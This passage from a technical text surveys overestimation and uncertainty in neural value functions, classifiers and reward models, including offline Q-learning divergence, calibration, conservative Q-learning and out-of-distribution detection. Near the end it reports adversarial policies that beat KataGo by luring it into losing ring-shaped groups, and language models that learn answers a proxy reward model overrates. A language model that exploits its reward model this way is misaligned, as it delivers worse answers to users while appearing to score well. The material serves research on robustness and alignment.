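In the ten-action example the excess approached a limit of 81, but in offline learning the values sometimes grow until the program crashes. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, trace this to the way that training on one input changes the network's output on others. For a small training step, the size of this side effect is proportional to the neural tangent kernel,

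k(x, x*) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x*)⟩,

where f is the network's output and ∇f is its gradient with respect to the parameters. A large kernel means that raising the output at x also raises it a lot at x*.

Suppose the dataset contains a single step. Let x be the recorded state and action, and let x* be the next state together with its highest-valued action. The gap between the target and the estimate is u = r + γf(x*) − f(x). A training step with a small learning rate η raises f(x) by η·k(x, x)·u, but it also raises f(x*) by η·k(x, x*)·u. The new gap is

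u · (1 + η[γk(x, x*) − k(x, x)]).

If the bracket is negative, the gap shrinks and training works as intended. If it is positive, the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. For example, with k(x, x) = 1, k(x, x*) = 2, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, and a gap of 1, one step raises the estimate by 0.1 and the target by 0.198. The gap is then 1.098, so the next step is larger. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. A negative gap could grow the same way and push both values down, but the maximum would then switch to another action with a higher value.

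For a full dataset, the bracket becomes a matrix of kernels between all the recorded inputs and the inputs used in the targets. The values diverge if this matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. On simulated robot tasks, the sign of the largest eigenvalue correctly separated the runs that diverged from those that did not. The theory also predicts that in a two-layer network with the simplest optimiser, the reciprocal of the gap falls linearly to zero, so the gap becomes infinite after a finite number of steps. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and correctly predicted a collapse at step 605, an unusually precise prediction for a theory of neural networks.

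The kernel can be larger between x and a distant x* than at x itself because ReLU networks become linear far from their training data. Tilting a line moves its far end more than its near end. In a two-input example, a change in the output near the origin came with a change about 4.5 times as large at a distant point. When values diverged, the highest-valued actions moved to the edge of the permitted range and stayed there, like the 40-degree turn in the driving example.

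Layer normalization makes the kernel shrink with distance. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, adding it to the value network prevented divergence, while dropout and weight decay, two common regularization methods, did not. A value that has stopped growing can still be wrong, and the recorded data still contain nothing to correct it.

The analysis does not cover targets computed from a running average of past networks or constraints that keep the program close to the recorded actions, both of which are common in practical algorithms. It also assumes that the kernel settles into a stable pattern, which Yue and colleagues observed in all their environments but could not explain. They do not extend the theory to programs that keep collecting new data.

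### The optimizer's curse

Selection has the same effect outside reinforcement learning. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied it in decision analysis, where a company might estimate the value of several projects and choose the highest. Let μ_i be the true value of option i and V_i an estimate that is right on average. If i* is the option with the highest estimate, then

E[V_i* − μ_i*] ≥ 0,

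so the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let j be the truly best option. Since V_i* is at least V_j and μ_i* is at most μ_j, the difference V_i* − μ_i* is at least V_j − μ_j, which averages zero.

If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.85σ with three options and 1.54σ with ten. Real differences between the options reduce this average. It is 0.54σ for three options whose true values are one σ apart, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of the 0.22σ they had published because of a simulation error. The average is also smaller when the options share errors. A company that overestimates the oil in a field will overrate every plan for developing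 it, which affects the choice between plans less than separate errors would.

Smith and Winkler's correction is Bayesian. It combines each estimate with a prior, which describes how true values vary before any analysis, and with a model of how far the estimates tend to miss. If the true values are normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

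m + (V − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The correction moves noisier estimates further towards m. Take m = 0 and τ = 1, and compare a familiar option with V = 1.2 and σ = 0.5 to an unfamiliar one with V = 3 and σ = 2. The corrected values are 0.96 and 0.6, so the familiar option ranks higher although its raw estimate is much lower. If we choose the option with the highest corrected value, its true value will match that corrected value on average, because the corrected value is already the average true value given the estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates.

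This guarantee holds only if the prior and the error model are right. If we assume σ = 0.5 for the unfamiliar option too, its corrected value is 2.4 and it still ranks highest.

Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the distributions should come from. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the options as a group. The model may not need to be exact. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a related method reduced bias more than existing ones in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But any such correction requires at least a rough σ for each option, and an ordinary value network outputs only V. On an unfamiliar input, whoever applies the correction has to guess the network's likely error without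 outcomes from similar inputs to check against.

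## Experiments on classifiers given unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have tested classifiers on many kinds of unfamiliar input, most often photographs. ImageNet, a standard collection, has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories. The networks in the early experiments are long out of date, but later work still uses many of the same tests.

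### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to get high confidence from a trained classifier. Their program altered images at random and, for each category, kept the image that the classifier had so far given the highest probability. One version altered individual pixels. The other evolved a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated shapes.

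Fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked like static but that a classifier of handwritten digits labeled with 99.99% confidence. An ImageNet classifier was harder to fool with images altered pixel by pixel. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence was only 22%, although 45 categories had an image at 99% or more. Patterned images reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as real photographs.

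The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Training only requires the classifier to distinguish each category from the other 999. Features like these are enough for that, and a picture can have them without looking like the object. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier assigns each category a far larger region of possible images than real photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region can then get a near-certain label even though it is far from every photograph, much as in the proofs about ReLU networks.

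Retraining the classifier with the fooling images in their own category failed on digits. After 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, the program still found new ones that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence on fooling images from 88% to 12%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had bred with the same drawing method, into the fooling category, apparently because it had learned to detect that method. Averaging three networks with different architectures didn't prevent fooling either, since 231 of the 1,000 categories still had an image with at least 90% confidence.

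These experiments show that such images exist, but they don't measure how often a classifier would receive one by chance. The program selected images for high confidence, just as the maximum in Q-learning selects for overestimates, so an input that wasn't selected this way is less likely to produce such extreme confidence.

### The highest probability as a warning sign

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested unfamiliar inputs that nobody had optimised. Their detector uses the maximum softmax probability,

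max_k p(y = k | x),

which is the probability of the classifier's top category, and flags an input if this falls below a threshold. AUROC here compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, instead of right answers with wrong ones.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Mean confidence on unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
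| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 93% | 0.61 |

A confidence of 91% is far too high for an image of random noise, but real digits usually scored even higher, so a threshold could separate the two fairly well. Similarly, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 80% on the test images it got wrong, but its confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Like model B in the earlier table, these classifiers gave misleading probabilities but ranked their inputs usefully.

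The detector did worst on blog posts given to a classifier that labels each word's part of speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the blog text is unusually close to the newspaper text. Failing to flag a blog post probably matters less, since the classifier may still label most of the words correctly.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this simple method as hard to beat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls it highly competitive, though the paper argues that the whole approach is mistaken.

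### Temperature scaling

Confidence scores can rank inputs well and still be inaccurate as percentages. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. The newer network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for the older one, and most of the newer network's calibration error was overconfidence.

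Guo and colleagues suggested that networks become overconfident because, once they classify nearly every training image correctly, they can still lower their training loss by raising their confidence. A larger network has more capacity to do this. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same images got worse. Calibration also worsened with greater depth and width, with batch normalization and with less weight decay, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these factors caused it.

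Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits z by one number T:

confidence = max_k softmax(z / T)_k.

The engineer trains the network as usual, then picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of labelled examples. With two categories and logits of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. The top category stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible correction, which replaced T with a matrix of numbers, overfitted the calibration examples and raised the ECE to 0.255.

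With two categories, a single temperature T doesn't change the order of the confidences, so it cannot improve AUROC. With more categories, the order can shift somewhat. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) studies the mathematical properties of temperature scaling, while *Calibration in One Go* (2026) presents an alternative that aims for accuracy and calibration together during training.

### Averaging many networks

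Temperature scaling uses only one network's logits. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed estimating uncertainty from an ensemble of networks. In the usual version, each network trains on the same data but starts from different random weights, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities.

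Suppose five networks classify a picture as A or B. Three give A a probability of 95%, and the other two give it 5%. The average is 59%, although no single network was in doubt. We can split this uncertainty into two parts using entropy, H, which is highest for an even split and zero for certainty:

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

The first term is 0.68 and the second is 0.20. The difference, 0.48, measures disagreement among the networks and estimates epistemic uncertainty. If all five networks had given A 59%, the average would be the same but the difference would be zero, as with a coin that everyone knows is slightly biased.

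For a Bayesian network, the average over weights θ, given the training data D, is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

No one can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference approximates the distribution over weights with a simpler one, such as an independent normal distribution for each weight, and averages the predictions of sampled networks. Monte Carlo dropout is easier to set up. It switches off random units during training, as ordinary dropout does, but keeps doing so at prediction time and averages the predictions from many passes.

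### Corrupted photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on inputs that became gradually less familiar. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to the test photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at five strengths each. The corruptions didn't change the correct labels, so they could measure both accuracy and calibration. They also tested networks that predict clicks on advertisements, replacing a growing share of the category data (such as codes describing an advertisement) with random values.

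The table gives the ECE across the corrupted datasets. A quarter of the corrupted versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
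| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 |

Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse under every method as corruption increased. On photographs, ensembles performed best, with an upper-quartile expected calibration error about a third of a single network's. Doubling the width of a single network did not produce a similar gain, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, but even that takes five times the computation of a single network.

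On the advertising data, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, and temperature scaling made calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues could not get variational inference to work well on ImageNet. Applying variational inference or dropout to the last layer alone mostly failed to beat an ordinary network on corrupted photographs.

They also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and mixed in sequences from 60 others. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

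### Why calibration does not carry over

Temperature scaling learns how often the classifier is right at each level of the logits. Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration examples and later inputs come from the same distribution. The trouble is that

P(correct | z) on familiar inputs ≠ P(correct | z) on unfamiliar ones.

A two-category classifier might give a logit of 2 to many sharp photographs and many blurred ones, but correctly classify about 88% of the sharp ones, as σ(2) implies, and only 60% of the blurred ones. Any rule that converts logits to confidence must give both groups the same confidence, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. A rule fitted on sharp photographs will give the blurred ones 88% confidence.

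An ensemble provides more information than a single logit if its members disagree about the blurred photographs, but the images that fooled three networks at once show that members don't always disagree.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that later architectures were better calibrated. The trend that Guo and colleagues observed in 2017, of more accurate networks giving worse probabilities, therefore does not hold in general. But a well-calibrated classifier can still be badly wrong about a kind of input that makes up little or none of its test data.

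### What detectors detect

Many out-of-distribution detectors look at a classifier's features, the activations just before its logits, instead of its probabilities. One common method computes the mean features μ_c of each training category c and the covariance Σ of the features around those means. It then scores an input with features e(x) by its squared distance from the nearest category,

min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

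and flags the input if the distance is large. The factor Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where familiar inputs already vary a lot.

Feature-based detectors test whether an input produces unusual features, and probability-based detectors test whether the classifier is uncertain which category to choose. Li and colleagues argue that these are the wrong tests, because neither establishes whether the input comes from a different distribution.

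A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy, but it had never needed features that separate dogs from cats. When it was given dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the distance method had an AUROC of 0.54. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it did real trucks. Detectors can also mistake familiar but ambiguous inputs for unfamiliar ones. Probability-based detectors could barely distinguish ImageNet photographs that contain several objects from photographs of new categories, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

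In larger tests, Li and colleagues evaluated 14 image classifiers on three collections of unfamiliar images. They set the threshold on the maximum softmax probability so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, and on average it also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. They ran a similar test on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, at least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions passed as familiar, so the detector was useless for recognising the new source. This may matter less to someone who only wants to know which answers to trust. The task is the same for captions, and the model may well have answered many of them correctly, in which case a warning would have been a false alarm.

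Larger networks trained on more varied data are better at detecting unfamiliar images, but the improvement is slow. To estimate the best possible performance, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with the largest network, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest collection was below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, which may be too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

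The standard remedies for poor detection also had limits:

- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give equal probabilities to every category on an extra set of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most test collections but not on handwritten digits, and it reduced accuracy on altered pictures of familiar categories by more than 10%.
- An extra "something else" category worked only for inputs like its training examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "something else", caught bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice.
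- A Bayesian approximation for the last layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the familiar training data grew. More data reduce uncertainty about the weights, but they do not make an absent category any more familiar.

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that models of the inputs themselves would be harder to fool, because such models could assign low probability to strange images. Li and colleagues found that a modern image generator trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting pictures of textures, though it did decently on photographs of plants and animals. Their one-dimensional example shows why a better model of familiar data need not be a better detector. Familiar values are normally distributed with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86.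 Flagging only high values gives 0.92, but this requires knowing in advance that the unfamiliar values tend to be high.

Someone testing a detector faces the same difficulty, because they have to choose the unfamiliar inputs, and that choice can determine which method performs best. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated and shifted handwritten digits, variational inference did better than every other method under strong shifts. It did worst on the advertising data, so an engineer who had tested only on digits would have chosen the worst method for that data. A good result on 80 kinds of corrupted photograph is evidence about those 80 and probably about similar ones, but it doesn't guarantee a good result on a kind of input that nobody thought to include.

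## Experiments on value functions and reward models

To test a value function, researchers can let the agent act, add up the rewards it receives and compare the total with the estimate. This is easy in simulated robotics and games, which provide most of the evidence on overestimation. Reward models are harder to test because the quantity they estimate is a human judgment.

### Training on another agent's data

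Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm similar to Q-learning that handles continuous actions such as joint movements. One network estimates Q(s, a), and another learns to output the action with the highest estimate.

In one experiment, two DDPG agents trained side by side for a million steps. The first acted, with a little random noise added to its actions, and stored every step in a shared memory. The second learned from the same memory with the same algorithm but never acted during training. It performed far worse than the first in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the first agent's were highly stable.

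Both agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, so those can't explain this gap. But they started with different networks, so they overrated different actions, and only the first agent could correct its overestimates by trying those actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues collected another million steps with much larger noise so that the data would cover many actions, but the value estimates were still highly unstable and the agent did poorly. When they trained an agent on a million steps from a fully trained expert, it soon switched to actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn the task.

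Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) addresses this problem by restricting which actions the agent may consider. A generative model learns to imitate the recorded actions and proposes several candidates, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. BCQ is plain imitation when there is one candidate and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the permitted adjustment grow.

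A proof supports the method for deterministic environments with finitely many states. In these, a policy's estimated value is free of extrapolation error under every reward function if and only if the policy uses only state-action pairs recorded in the data. In the experiments, BCQ's estimates were stable, and on every task it matched or beat the agent that had collected the data. When trained on data from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily otherwise, BCQ did much better than that expert. Plain imitation was better than BCQ only when the demonstrations were clean.

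*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a similar failure on Atari games. Existing algorithms trained on one agent's recorded play did worse than that agent. The algorithms with the best scores also had stable value estimates, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions scored highest.

### Conservative Q-learning

Another approach lets the agent consider any action but lowers the values of actions that the data do not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training loss. For a recorded state s and action a_data, the loss is

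α · [log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)] + ½ (target − Q(s, a_data))².

The first part is the penalty, with strength α, and the second is ordinary Q-learning. The logarithm of the sum is a soft maximum, close to the highest value among all the actions available in s. Training therefore lowers the highest values in each state and raises the value of the recorded action.

Suppose the recorded action has a value of 2 and an absent action has a value of 5. The soft maximum is 5.05, so the bracket is 3.05, and training pushes the absent action's value down strongly. If the absent action's value were 0, the bracket would be 0.13 and the push would be about an eighth as strong. The penalty acts mainly on absent actions with high estimates, which are the ones the maximum in the Q-learning target would select.

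Kumar and colleagues also analysed a version that lowers each action in proportion to π(a), the probability that the agent would choose it. If p(a) is the action's share of the recorded choices and each value is a separate entry in a table, the values settle at

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a)/p(a) − 1).

If the data for a state contain action A 99% of the time and action B 1% of the time, and the agent would choose each half the time, the penalty lowers B's value by 49α and raises A's by about 0.5α. The average over the agent's choices falls by about 24α. Kumar and colleagues proved that this average is at most the true value if α is large enough, though individual values can still be too high. The proof assumes that every action has some probability in the data, and they extended it to neural networks only in special cases.

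Overestimation was measured on three Hopper datasets as the value each agent predicted for its own behaviour minus the true value. The "medium" data come from one partly trained agent, and the other two datasets combine data from several agents.

| Method | Medium and expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| Same, without raising recorded actions | −151 | −23 | −157 |
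| Lowest of 2 networks | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 networks | 24,000 | 2,500 | 885,000 |
| BEAR, which keeps the agent close to recorded actions | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |

Conservative Q-learning was the only approach that avoided overestimation on all three datasets. Taking the lowest value in an ensemble, a common form of pessimism, reduced the overestimates but left them enormous even with 20 networks. Adding networks did not always help. On the medium data, the error rose from 438 million with four networks to 1.1 trillion with ten.

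Taking the lowest of several estimates corrects only for errors that differ between the networks. If these errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the lowest of 20 estimates is on average 1.9σ below the mean. If all 20 networks overestimate a value by about 50, with a standard deviation of 1 between them, the lowest estimate is still about 48 too high, and bootstrapping then spreads that error to other states.

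Conservative Q-learning also led to better behaviour, particularly on data from several agents. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, it scored 49 on the mixed Hopper data, compared with 25 for the next best method and 3.5 for the uncorrected algorithm. On data from a single agent, its advantage was generally small. The uncorrected algorithm's scores on another simulated robot fit the explanation that its errors come from actions missing from the data. It scored 31 after training on random behaviour but −2 after training on expert behaviour, presumably because the random data covered many more actions.

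### The cost of caution

In the example with actions A and B, suppose that A is worth 5 and the network estimates B at 20. With α = 0.1, the penalty lowers B's estimate to 15.1, and B still ranks first. With α = 1, the penalty lowers it to −29, and A ranks first. If B really is worth 20, the stronger penalty makes the agent give up 15 points of reward. The penalty depends on how rarely B appears in the data, so it is the same whether the estimate of 20 is accurate or far off.

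The design of the penalty strongly affects the estimates. Without the raising term, the method underestimated the value by 157 on the medium data, about 20 times as much as the full method did. Underestimation does harm when the penalty on good but rare actions is so heavy that the agent only repeats what the data already contain. Underestimating every action equally would leave their ranking unchanged.

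*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) aims to reduce this excess pessimism. Its training targets follow the recorded behaviour for several steps, rather than one, before using an estimate. This keeps the learned values closer to those of the recorded behaviour, so the method has less need for a large penalty. Kim and Oh report better results than single-step methods on a standard set of offline tasks.

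### Disagreement between a model and a value function

Conservative Q-learning returns one number for each action, so a low value can mean either that the action is bad or that the data rarely contain it. A separate measure of uncertainty would distinguish these cases, and the agent could choose whether to avoid or explore an unfamiliar situation.

Some agents already produce several estimates that one can compare. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied agents that learn a model of their environment as well as a value function v. Such an agent can estimate the value of a state directly, or it can simulate k steps with the model, add up the predicted rewards and apply the value function to the last simulated state:

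v_k(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k v(s_k).

If the model and the value function were perfect, these estimates would agree for every k. Filos and colleagues use the standard deviation of the estimates as the uncertainty signal. For example, estimates of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.81 suggest a familiar state, while estimates of 0.80, 0.45 and 0.10 have a standard deviation of 0.29 and suggest an unfamiliar one. The calculation needs only one model and one value function.

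They tested the signal on five video games from Procgen, which can generate many levels of the same game. After training, the estimates disagreed little on the training levels and more on levels that the agent had never seen. As the number of training levels grew, both the disagreement and the drop in performance on unseen levels shrank. One would expect epistemic uncertainty to behave this way.

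The signal was also useful for choosing actions. In a simulated walking task, Filos and colleagues removed all the smaller rewards, so the agent was rarely rewarded. The original agent scored 80 out of 1,000. Planning with the average of the estimates raised this to 210, and seeking out states where the estimates disagreed raised it to 330. An ordinary ensemble of value functions reached 280. Each score is an average of only three runs and has a wide error range, so the results don't establish that one method is better. In a small grid world, a cautious agent instead avoided states where the estimates disagreed.

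A model and a value function can agree and both be wrong. For example, a model that predicts no reward anywhere agrees perfectly with a value function that is zero everywhere, no matter how much reward the environment contains. Filos and colleagues note that training the two to agree can produce this kind of agreement without accuracy. Their method avoids it by training both on real data, but far from those data both can still be wrong in ways that agree.

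### Uncertainty about the future

A familiar action can still lead to states the training data don't cover. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, UVU, to detect this. An older technique, random network distillation, trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The copy is good on inputs like the training data and poor elsewhere, so the copying error measures how unfamiliar the current state and action are, but not how unfamiliar the later states are.

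UVU turns the copying task into a value-learning problem. From the fixed random network g, it creates an artificial reward for each recorded step,

r_g = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the agent would take next. The value function for these rewards is g itself, because adding γ g(s′, a′) to the reward gives back g(s, a). A second network u then learns from the artificial rewards by bootstrapping, and (u − g)² measures the uncertainty.

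Suppose the data contain only action a, and we want the value of a policy that takes action a in the first two states and the unrecorded action b in the third. In the third state, u was never trained on b, so it differs from g by some amount e. In the second state, training sets u to r_g plus γ times its own estimate for b in the third state, which leaves an error of γe. The error in the first state is γ²e. With γ = 0.7 and e = 1, the error is 0.7 in the second state and 0.49 in the first. The error in the first state therefore indicates missing data two steps ahead, even though the data include the action taken in the first state.

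Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value functions trained from different random initial weights. One network with M outputs gives an estimate with the same distribution as the sample variance of M + 1 separate networks.

They tested this on a task where an agent must open a door of a given colour in a grid. The recorded agent was an expert that systematically failed at some doors, such as any on the north wall. Before each attempt, the learning agent could reject some of the colours, and most methods rejected those with the highest uncertainty. The scores below are average rewards on the tasks the learning agent attempted.

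| Method | Smallest grids | Largest grids |
|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU matched the ensemble of 35 networks with much less computation. Basic random network distillation did worse than random rejection, because nearly all the tasks appeared in the data and the gaps were in later steps. A modified version that takes later steps into account did much better, scoring 10.41 and 5.64.

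UVU's error matches the variance of an ensemble, so it cannot reveal mistakes that all the networks in the ensemble share. In Zanger and colleagues' formula, the recorded rewards affect the networks' average prediction but not their variance. If every network extrapolates the rewards upwards in the same mistaken way, the mistake does not affect the variance, which is large only where the random starting weights still affect the prediction.

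### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go offers a harder test than any fixed dataset, because an opponent can steer the game towards positions that a program misjudges. KataGo is an open-source Go program that resembles AlphaZero in its network, search and self-play training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries solely to beat it. The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position, which they did to predict its replies, but they had no access to its weights.

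The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass while it was behind on points. Training this adversary took about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and repeated the training. The second adversary exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into losing a large group of stones arranged in a ring.

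This second adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the modified KataGo without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo searching ten million positions per move, it won 72%. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

These results come from the whole program, so they don't isolate the value network. But a search of ten million positions should reveal a threatened group if the network evaluates the resulting positions correctly, so KataGo's losses suggest that its value estimates for these positions were badly wrong. This is probably because KataGo learned from games against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot rarely exploits it, so the training games contain few examples that could correct it.

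The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without retraining, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves. Separately trained networks can therefore share a serious error, and comparing programs may fail to detect it. Timbers and others independently attacked a replica of AlphaZero, winning 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it searched 800 positions per move.

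KataGo's developers responded by starting some of its self-play training games, eventually a few tenths of a percent, from ring-attack positions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. After more training, however, that adversary won 47% of games against the May 2023 network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, which had received more than twice as much of this defensive training, even when that network searched 65,536 positions per move. A human expert could also replicate these attacks.

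Training on known failures fixed those failures but left others that a new search could find, as it did with the fooling images for classifiers. KataGo remains far stronger than human players in ordinary games, and only an opponent who looks for these positions is likely to reach them often. But many programs that use other learned value functions include such a search by design, because they optimize against the value function itself.

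### When higher scores mean worse answers

In post-training with a reward model, the language model may learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. Checking this with people would require very many judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaces the human judges with a "gold" reward model. The researchers trained other reward models, called proxies, on preferences from the gold model. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and used the gold model to measure the quality of those answers.

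The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, enough optimization made the gold score fall while the proxy score kept rising.

The amount of optimization is the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. This is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives it, is

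R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here R is the change in gold score, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting level at e times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks 1.36 above its starting level at d = 2.7, where the KL divergence is 7.4. The gain is gone at a KL divergence of 55, and beyond that the answers are worse than before training.

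Random error in the proxy doesn't fully explain the fall in quality. Suppose each answer's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent normal error with the same spread for every answer. The expected quality is then a fixed fraction of the proxy score, by the formula for correcting the optimizer's curse. Selecting answers with higher scores would raise expected quality by less than it raised the score, but would never lower it. For quality to fall, the errors must get larger or more lopsided as the score rises, which we would expect if optimization pushes answers away from those the proxy was trained on.

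The gold model is only a stand-in for human preferences, and because it is also a trained network, it may misjudge strange answers too. A fall in its score shows that the two models' scores have diverged. The effect of more preference data is less clear than that of a larger reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for it.

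Direct alignment methods, which train the language model on preference pairs without first building a reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the same curve fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace gold scores. That curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated. Correcting for length during training did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

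### Ensembles of reward models

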